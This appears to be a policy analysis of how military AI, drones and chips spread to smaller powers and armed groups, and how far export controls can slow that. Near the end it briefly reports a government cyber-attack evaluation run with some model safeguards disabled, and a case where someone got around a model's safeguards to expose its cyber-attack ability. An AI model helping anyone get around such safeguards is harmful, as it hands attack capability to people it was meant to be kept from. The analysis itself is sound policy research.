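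Armed groups also learn from video. In February 2025 JNIM attacked army positions in Burkina Faso with FPV drones that dropped explosives packed in plastic water bottles. The Egmont Institute says JNIM learned by watching state forces and the war in Ukraine. That is plausible, but similar tactics are weak evidence of where a group learned them. Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial quadcopters in Iraq and Syria years before the full-scale war in Ukraine, and JNIM could have copied Islamic State or worked out the tactic alone.

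Footage can show fighters what targets a drone can destroy and where to aim, but it is much less useful for learning to repair a video link or handle a fuse safely. People mostly acquire such tacit knowledge through practice or from someone who already has it, so a few visiting trainers may matter more than thousands of clips.

Chatbots might do part of a trainer's job by answering a beginner's questions as they come up. In ADF Magazine's *Drone terror rising* (2026), the researcher Niccola Milnes says of extremists, "You use AI to teach you how to use AI." No one has measured how much this has helped any group in the Sahel.

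### The claim that ISWAP uses offline AI

The Egmont Institute cites a UN report of February 2026 for the claim that ISWAP's stockpiling of drones has been "accelerated by offline AI tools" that help them evade detection and jamming. If true, this would be strong evidence that military AI has already reached an armed group with very modest means.

Two UN reports to the Security Council from that month, the monitoring team's and the *Twenty-second report of the Secretary-General on the threat posed by ISIL (Da’esh)* (2026), describe ISWAP buying drone parts and reassembling them. Neither mentions offline AI in connection with its drones. Both find that terrorist groups have become better at using AI, mainly for propaganda, but that this is not a "step change" in capability. The Egmont brief also links to APA News' *UN sounds alarm over ISIS expansion and drone use across Africa*, which covers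 the imported parts but doesn't mention AI.

Before the UN reports appeared, Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) made a similar claim about JNIM, which belongs to a rival network. They wrote that commercial drones modified with consumer tools and "offline artificial intelligence" were now enough for increasingly lethal operations. The Egmont brief may have combined the two accounts.

ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, goes further and reports that terrorist groups have used drones that find and attack targets without a human operator. But the same article quotes Milnes and Lyammouri as saying that greater onboard autonomy "could emerge over time", which suggests they did not think it had arrived. In August 2026 a United Nations official told the Security Council that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI, but this statement is too general to confirm the claim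 about ISWAP's drones.

The February reports therefore do not support the claim, and nobody has published good evidence for it elsewhere. The claim is plausible because free image-recognition software runs on cheap chips. A captured drone with a readable targeting program, like the one Ukrainian investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia, would confirm it. Seeing a drone keep flying through jamming would not be enough, because it might be controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

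### What still comes from abroad

Countries that assemble their own drones can still depend on China for parts. China supplies about 80% of the world's quadcopter market, including flight controllers, motors and thermal sensors, according to The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025). Ukrainian industry made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024, but a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI finds that Chinese export restrictions have severely strained production. FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) cites a Ukrainian think tank's finding that the industry relied overwhelmingly on Chinese parts despite those restrictions.

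Ukraine's drone output is so large that switching suppliers is hard. RUSI's *The Dronization of War* puts Ukraine's supply at around 9,000 drones of all kinds a day. If all of them were quadcopters, they would need 36,000 motors a day, each with permanent magnets. In RUSI's *Times Radio Breakfast* (2025), the researcher Robert Tollast says that such magnets are very hard to get outside China and cost a lot more. He says germanium, which night-vision systems need, is another weak point. He does not expect even NATO countries to match Ukraine's output in the foreseeable future without Chinese materials and parts.

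Dependence on services can be more dangerous than dependence on parts, because a supplier can cut off a service immediately. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink in the area. In 2026 the American satellite company Planet Labs announced that it would indefinitely withhold its imagery of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Gupta, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company would release images only case by case, such as for "urgent, mission-critical requirements".

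The loss of imagery would affect a targeting program that looks for missile launchers more than a drone that navigates by image matching. The program needs pictures taken that day, while the drone could keep using its stored pictures for as long as the ground looked much the same.

| What the country depends on | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|
| Motors, magnets and sensors | Existing drones still fly, and production falls as stocks run out |
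| Satellite images | Old images remain usable, and new ones stop at once |
| A satellite internet link | Drones that need the link lose it at once |
| A language model in a foreign company's data centre | Access stops at once |
| A downloaded open-weight model | The model keeps running on the country's own computers |
| A weapon whose maker keeps the source code | The weapon still works, but its owner can't freely modify it |

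The last row describes India's French-made Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare system, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. Gupta expects AI targeting systems to create this problem in all their parts at once.

A data centre on home soil does not fully solve the problem either. American law can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Data centres are also targets, and Iranian drones have hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain and the UAE.

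### Catching up or becoming clients

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a research paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that military spending could help smaller powers catch up in AI. Governments are spending more on defence and want suppliers they can trust, so local companies gain customers and can grow. Some of their skills and products then spread to the civilian economy. Bego points out that Silicon Valley began with defence contracts, and sees promising industries in Israel, South Korea, Ukraine, Britain and the European Union.

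She divides the AI race into three races: developing the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding uses for it. Smaller countries are at a disadvantage in the first but could do well in the other two. They would benefit further if investors lost patience with the cost of the most advanced models and turned to cheaper, open ones.

Investment so far does not clearly favour smaller powers. Bego reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. That figure includes American companies, and large American technology firms invested over $300 billion in AI infrastructure that year. Silicon Valley is also an awkward precedent for smaller powers, because its early customer was the richest military in the world. Bego calls her conclusions speculative and does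 not assess how useful the systems would be in battle.

Gupta reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that middle powers are becoming clients who rent their military AI from companies that answer to foreign governments. By her figures, 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and South Korea is putting $75 billion into "sovereign" AI that runs on Nvidia chips. A supplier could quietly slow a service down or substitute an older model, and the customer might struggle to prove it. She also warns that two countries at war might depend on the same cloud company, whose decisions about service could affect the outcome.

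Her essay is an opinion piece, and it treats very different kinds of dependence as equally serious. Nvidia can refuse to sell South Korea more chips, but the ones already there will keep working. No company can remotely replace a model that a military has downloaded, and on MA-Bench the best open-weight model did about as well as leading closed ones.

Gupta and Bego could both be right, since Bego is mainly concerned with who can build and sell AI and Gupta with who can switch it off. Ukraine has a thriving drone industry but would be in serious trouble without Chinese parts. To find out how dependent it is, a country could disconnect its foreign services during an exercise and see which systems still work a day later. It could also estimate how many weeks of production its stock of parts would allow.

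### Software that leaves no customs entry

Customs officers can count drones, but model weights can cross a border over the internet without appearing in trade statistics. They are also free to copy, so even a complete list of downloads would not show how many military units were using them.

Counts of drones are therefore a poor substitute for data on AI. If a country imports 1,000 drones a year and its engineers begin installing software that guides them through jamming, the drones become much more effective but the import figures stay the same. Another country might import ten times as many drones and pilot them all manually.

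Chips are easier to trace than software, but they are dual-use, so a shipment of Nvidia computers to a smaller power might be going to a warehouse or a weapons factory.

Wreckage is far more informative than import figures. Investigators who recover a drone can check whether it carries a computer capable of running AI and, if the memory is unencrypted, what the software was for. If Ukraine or a UN team published the share of recovered drones that carried AI software each month, others could track the spread of AI across drone models and armed groups, although the sample would over-represent drones that failed or crashed.

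Planning and logistics software leaves no wreckage, so a general staff could be using a downloaded model to draft its plans, or a program like Baek's to order its shells, without outsiders knowing. They would have to rely on contracts, job advertisements, leaks and what officers choose to reveal, and armies have reasons both to boast about such software and to hide it.

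## What past controls show about controlling knowledge

Governments have been most successful at keeping dangerous technologies from other states when those technologies depended on something inspectors could find and count. AI is harder to control this way because a trained model is only a file.

### What inspectors can count

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state has to build large plants to make either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls the approximate amount needed for one bomb a "significant quantity". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors measure the material at a site and compare the result with the operator's records, so they may notice if some is missing.

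Counting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, they could miss 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and repeated visits.

The thresholds for missile exports are based on hardware. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Other governments can estimate both figures from a missile's size and test flights. A Shahed flies much further than 300 km, but its warhead is far lighter than 500 kg, so the strictest rules don't cover it. An FPV drone is below both thresholds. Adding software that helps a drone find its target doesn't change its range or payload.

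Inspectors can't detect the theft of a model by checking whether anything is missing, as they might with plutonium, because copying leaves the original in place. A 512-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers can't yet examine a model's weights and show what harm it might do in a way that every expert would accept.

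Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats them as possible to monitor, largely because so few companies can make the advanced ones. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half the technical advances behind two large language models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect.

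Both works are about the most advanced AI, whereas a drone's guidance software needs very little computing power. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes a similar objection to a 2023 US order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold when the paper was written, although militaries were already adapting commercial models for intelligence and targeting. A small model built for one military task could be more useful than a large one and still fall far below the threshold.

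| Technology | What a controller can count | What it takes to copy | Civilian relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Large plants and years of work | Nuclear power |
| Long-range missiles | Range, payload and test flights | Factories, engines and testing | Space rockets |
| Encryption software | Length of the secret key | A download | Online banking and private messages |
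| Trained AI models | Chips, mainly for the largest models | A download, plus hardware to run it | Software for offices, warehouses and commercial drones |

### Three attempts to control software and machines

The United States tried to control encryption exports by limiting the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. For much of the 1990s, the usual limit for exported software was 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a computer testing a million a second can try in less than 13 days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. But a programmer can change the key length by editing the software, which is much easier than changing a missile's payload.

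Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, judge that export controls on encryption failed. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, companies complained about the restrictions, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Supporters of one encryption program, PGP, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports a similar argument that people would evade export controls on general-purpose AI models in the same ways they pirate software.

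The comparison with encryption is good for open-weight models but much weaker for closed ones. Any competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, whereas training one of the best models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can therefore keep such a model to itself, if it can stop thieves from copying the file. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that even then, outsiders can train their own model on the closed model's answers.

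During the Cold War, a committee of Western allies called COCOM restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. It mostly dealt with machines and blueprints, and the allies made many of the best machines. Some technology still leaked. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. But smugglers had to ship each machine, whereas every military that wants a leaked AI model can copy it.

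COCOM is a better precedent for controlling chips than for controlling models. It also depended on agreement among the main suppliers, and the main suppliers of AI have no such agreement. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, and China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their export control list, after companies had sold hacking tools to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems and know-how used to create and operate software that gets past a computer's defences. Security researchers objected that they needed the same things to find flaws and warn the people affected. The United States withdrew its first draft of the rules, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial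 Intelligence* (2018) cites the difficulty of regulating encryption and network security tools through such controls as a warning for AI policy.

The episode is mainly a lesson in how to word a rule. A ban on "software that can identify military vehicles" would also restrict researchers, aid agencies and companies that make ordinary image-recognition programs. But the episode does not rule out controls on companies that sell finished systems to armies. Italy withdrew the general export licence of one such company, Hacking Team, in 2016. A government could likewise license sales of a complete targeting system even if it could not control the free software inside it.

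### Telling military use from civilian use

Almost every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the difference depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need detailed access to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating then reveals too much for governments to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

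The main example is space. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, with no provision for inspections. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies depended on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might disclose so much information that the risk would be unacceptable.

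Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, they worried only about nuclear secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept such intrusive inspections because the inspections revealed little about anything else.

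They tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which they split into periods, making 29 cases. They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Of these, only biological weapons produced an agreement, which has no verification system.

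That record is impressive, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves classified both the technologies and the outcomes. Some failures may also have simpler explanations. For example, no treaty limits military lorries, probably because few governments have ever wanted one.

Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support other weapons or serve logistics, so their data do not cover AI for logistics and planning. They expect that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone, but add that states would gain little from restraining them. They also predict that international controls on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because inspectors would need to see inside systems that armed forces and companies use for many other things.

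The first part of the prediction looks right for most of this software. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) gives the example of a model that detects illegal fishing boats and can identify military vessels equally well. A program that forecasts demand for tyres works the same way whether they are for taxis or army lorries, and software that keeps a camera drone pointed at a cyclist does much the same job as software that keeps an attack drone pointed at a vehicle.

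However, the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. Later that decade it began putting missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like space launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits in the 1970s.

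Drones, by contrast, have become harder to control. Vaynman and Volpe put them in the dead zone only from 2006, as cheap commercial models became common. AI software seems more likely to follow drones than missiles, since a military can run it on ordinary chips in an ordinary building. A few narrow uses might be exceptions, such as AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear knowledge spread too

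The fact that knowledge spreads does not make control hopeless. Nuclear knowledge has spread widely since 1945, yet only nine states have the bomb.

In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested how far newcomers could get in designing a nuclear bomb using only unclassified material. It asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons for a credible design. They produced one, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates.

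MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a nuclear bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as a design. Tacit knowledge is the skills and know-how that people have but haven't fully written down. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, anyone who wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

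MacKenzie's longer version of the argument, in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with weapons designers and on the history of nuclear programmes. The physicists who planned the first bomb badly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to make crucibles for molten plutonium. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, because biologists were good at handling tiny samples.

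Countries that tried to copy the bomb had similar trouble:

| Country | What it started with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed description and diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs | First test after four years, slightly longer than the original project |
| Britain | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they helped write from memory | First test after five years |
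| Iraq | Western furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs | No bomb by 1991, after about 15 years |

Iraq is the closest past case to a smaller power today, because it bought much of its equipment instead of making it. But it still lacked skilled people. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if Iraq's planned bomb fell off a desk, because the design was so close to a chain reaction.

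These durations exaggerate the importance of design skill. All three countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie acknowledges that the record does not separate this work from design. Israel also set Iraq back by bombing a reactor in 1981. MacKenzie noted in the 1990s that the first tests of later nuclear programmes all seemed to have worked, which would be surprising if the skills were extremely hard to recreate. North Korea's first test, in 2006, went much less well, however. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

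MacKenzie concludes only that the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction, slowing a programme and giving others more time to detect it. Military AI faces similar friction, because FPV pilots need months of practice and planning software needs engineers to prepare its data.

But nuclear control also depended on a scarce material that every weapons programme needs, and AI has no equivalent. A trained model's file also contains some of the skill needed for its task. Fuchs's diagram showed Soviet engineers what to build, but they still had to learn how to build it. A trained image-recognition model can already recognise a tank, so an army that copies the file doesn't have to spend years training analysts to do the same. Skill stored in a file also isn't lost when people retire. MacKenzie notes that machines can take over skills that were once tacit, and warns against simply extrapolating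 from the 1940s for this reason.

### AI as a substitute for experienced people

AI assistants could make it even easier to acquire and use such knowledge by doing the work of experts or teaching beginners. The evidence for this is strongest for work done entirely on a computer.

In Project Pilot and in Baek's test, language models wrote drone and inventory software that would once have needed specialists. But Project Pilot does not show that a model could replace an experienced drone engineer, because the people the model competed against were not full-time roboticists.

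Neither test involved hands-on skills. A beginner can send a chatbot a photograph of a faulty drone and ask what went wrong, which helps far more than a manual. That help may still not be enough for a task such as handling a fuse, where the first mistake can be fatal.

Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that software can replace skilled people. Iraq's computer programs did not make up for its shortage of them, and American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even their own enormous programs still needed human judgement. Modern AI models, however, are much more flexible than those programs, since they can write new software and answer questions about it.

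A smaller power may soon need far fewer specialist programmers to adapt a model to its drones or supply system, but it will still need pilots, mechanics and officers who know how to use the model's output. So controls that rely on a shortage of programmers are likely to weaken sooner than those that rely on a shortage of experienced military trainers.

### How long a control can delay anyone

Controls on the best closed models delay other states only until an equally useful open-weight model is released or training their own becomes cheap enough.

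The gap between open and closed models varies greatly by task. On MA-Bench's planning test, the best open-weight model scored about as well as leading closed ones, at least under the word limit. The gap was much larger in a July 2026 evaluation, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, in which British and American government institutes tested models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. In a simulated corporate network, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got worse results from them.

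If open-weight models improve as fast as the best public models have, they will close the cyber gap in about a year. Kimi K3 was 11.5 steps behind, or 36% of the total. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on another simulated attack to completing more than half of it. The estimate is very rough, because the two simulations were different and progress may not be steady.

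Costs are also falling quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model costs $C$ to train today and a state can spend $B$, the wait in months is

$$t = 8 \log_2\left(\frac{C}{B}\right)$$

A state with $5 million to spend would have to wait just under three years to afford a model that costs $100 million. Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait, while a lack of data or skilled staff would lengthen it. The formula fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that by 2026 less than $10 million was enough to match a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier.

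The cost of using a model falls even faster. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a military that spends $1 million on model use today could buy the same performance for about $77,000 next year.

The fastest route sets the delay. If the state with $5 million can download an equally good open-weight model after a year, the control delays it by one year, not three. If a published model is already good enough, the control doesn't delay it at all. This is probably true of much of the software that forecasts demand, allocates lorries or guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight.

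A year's delay can still be valuable in war. Russia and Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in under 12 weeks, so a side with a year's lead could go through four such rounds of adaptation before its enemy had the same model. The lead can also last, because the best closed models keep improving while others catch up with the old ones. A lead helps most where the newest model is clearly better, as in cyber attacks, and least where an older one is good enough.

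China might also stop its companies from publishing their best models, for example if someone used one against Chinese interests. Smaller powers would then fall further behind the leaders, but they would keep every model they had already downloaded.

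## Proposals to restrict supply

A government or company can restrict supply only if it controls something that buyers need and can't easily get elsewhere. For military AI, that could be a chip, a drone part, a whole drone, a model or an account with an AI company. Between September 2025 and November 2026 the United States loosened its export rules for drones and tightened those for large data centres.

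### Data-centre chips and cloud access

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap in November 2026 with a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites.

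Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless an American company owns the buyer. The Bureau thinks buyers in these countries are unusually likely to pass the chips on to someone else. Such diversion also concerns lawmakers in Washington, who are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

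Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a lot of computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so renting 400 H100s in each of two linked centres would exceed the threshold.

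A company that stayed just below the threshold could not train one of the largest models in a useful time. 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, among the largest models published, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That is about 2% of the threshold.

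| Capability | Computing it needs | Effect of data-centre chip controls | Restriction that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Thousands of data-centre chips | Large | None |
| Planning with a closed model | An internet connection | Indirect, through the supplier | Government and company decisions about access |
| Planning with a large published model | One or a few servers | Small for most countries | Limits on publishing future models |
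| Running a small published model | One good computer | Hardly any | None once someone has downloaded it |
| Routing supplies | A laptop | Hardly any | None |
| Guiding a cheap drone | A small chip on the drone | Hardly any | Controls on small chips and parts |
| Flying a large armed drone | The maker's own equipment | Hardly any | Missile and arms-export rules |

The November rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The details may change, because the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The older chip controls did not stop Chinese companies from publishing the best open-weight models, although those models might have been better without the controls.

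Most smaller powers never planned to train a large model, so these controls seem not to affect them. Defenders of the controls can argue that smaller powers download models trained by Chinese companies, so slowing training in China eventually slows them too. This is true of future models, but the controls don't affect models that are already available.

Controls on chips would matter more if the amount of computing power a military could use to run models became decisive. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists whether this will happen among the most important open questions. It notes that models can solve some problems only with enough computing power to reason at length. On MA-Bench's planning test, however, much longer reasoning changed the scores very little. Several security experts interviewed for the paper thought that adoption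 would matter more than computing power. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

### Small chips for drones

Rules on data-centre chips do not cover the small computers that drones carry. Nvidia advertises its Jetson AGX Orin at up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of at most 2,200, below the main threshold of 4,800 for a single data-centre chip. Most smaller powers can buy Jetsons freely, but American rules bar sales to Russia and Iran and restrict sales to the Chinese military. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan also keep a common list of 50 categories of goods that Russia wants for its weapons, with processors and other chips at the top.

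Jetson modules still turn up in Russian drones because resellers can buy them legally and ship them on. Hundreds would fit in a suitcase. The sanctions may still act like a tax. If smuggling doubles the price of a $250 computer, a $1,000 drone costs $1,250, and the same budget buys 20% fewer drones. Russia can probably tolerate that, but it would get more drones if it could order directly from the manufacturer.

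A company on an American blacklist can also buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the affiliates of some blacklisted companies, but suspended the change two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. Ending it would be one of the easier ways to tighten supply, since the rule already exists.

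The United States could go further and require a licence for every export of a small AI chip. This would affect drones and ground robots but not planning, and it would affect logistics only where robots carry the supplies. It would also burden the warehouses, farms and universities that use the same chips, and buyers could switch to the competing chips that GovAI describes. A narrower rule could require distributors to find out who is behind large orders from new resellers. It would miss small orders, but a country that wants to put AI on thousands of drones a month could not easily rely on those.

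### Drones and their parts

China has the most power over the supply of drone parts because it makes so many of them. Since September 2023 it has required licences to export certain engines, thermal cameras, radios and lasers for drones, and has banned exports of civilian drones for military use. Its restrictions have strained production in Ukraine, but output there has kept growing. Controls on parts can therefore raise costs and cause shortages without preventing a determined country from building drones in huge numbers.

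The United States has instead loosened its export controls. In January 2026 it let companies export commercial drones to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence if the drones fly for less than an hour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* gave the drones' "broad foreign availability" as a reason. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*, the Bureau said that consumers could now cheaply buy abilities that had once given armies an advantage.

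A second rule, in August 2026, went further. According to the law firm WSGR, companies can now export most commercial drones that fly for less than three hours to almost any country without a licence. The exceptions are Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the parts of Ukraine under sanctions. For six other countries, including China, Iraq and Venezuela, exporters have to check that the drones are not for military use. The rule also loosened controls on the drones' software to match, but it placed some simple drones under the military-use checks for the first time.

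Separate missile rules apply to any drone with a range of 300 km or more, whatever its flying time. A drone that cruises at 100 km/h for just under three hours stays below that limit, but one that cruises at 150 km/h reaches it in two hours. If a maker gives a military customer even one feature that no civilian version would have, the drone may come under stricter rules for military goods.

The August rule also keeps tight controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation equipment. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026), the Bureau's reason is that an adversary could buy a cheap drone just to remove its expensive sensor. This seems sensible, since a good thermal camera or gyroscope is harder to replace than a quadcopter.

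Armies and armed groups can already buy ordinary Chinese quadcopters and convert them into weapons, so refusing to sell them American ones would mostly help Chinese manufacturers. The objection that the looser rules help arm these buyers would be much stronger if American companies began selling civilian drones with navigation or target-tracking software that customers could not get elsewhere.

On the same day as the August rule, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones of 100% on those over 25 kg or with thermal imagers, and 25% on most others. The government hopes to increase American production and depend less on foreign parts. The tariffs could hurt countries that hope to sell drones to the United States, but they do not restrict what other countries can buy. Imports from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and two other countries can qualify for lower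 rates. Ukraine and Turkey, two of the most successful drone makers among smaller powers, are not on the list.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime used to be a serious obstacle to exports of drones large enough to carry 500 kg for 300 km, but the United States has weakened it in steps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes how the first Trump administration began in 2020 to treat some large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to a less restricted category. The Biden administration kept this policy.

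In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Officials therefore now consider each sale of the largest drones under the country's general policy on arms transfers, instead of applying the Missile Technology Control Regime's strong presumption against such sales. Gordon (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, gives the MQ-9 Reaper as an example of a drone that the United States can now export more easily. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia.

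An American official told Reuters the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". China is not a member of the regime, and Turkey's TB2 is too small for its strictest rules, so American restraint was not keeping armed drones off the market. But reinterpreting the regime to sell drones sets a dangerous precedent, because the regime is voluntary and another member could reinterpret it to sell missiles. The State Department says the regime remains important to American policy, but other members now have less reason to turn down a profitable sale.

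The regime has no bearing on logistics or planning software, and almost none on cheap drones or on the targeting software in large ones.

### Model weights and access to models

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not restrict open-weight models. The rule gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, almost completely shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights.

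The government can still restrict a particular company's models by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the government reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks.

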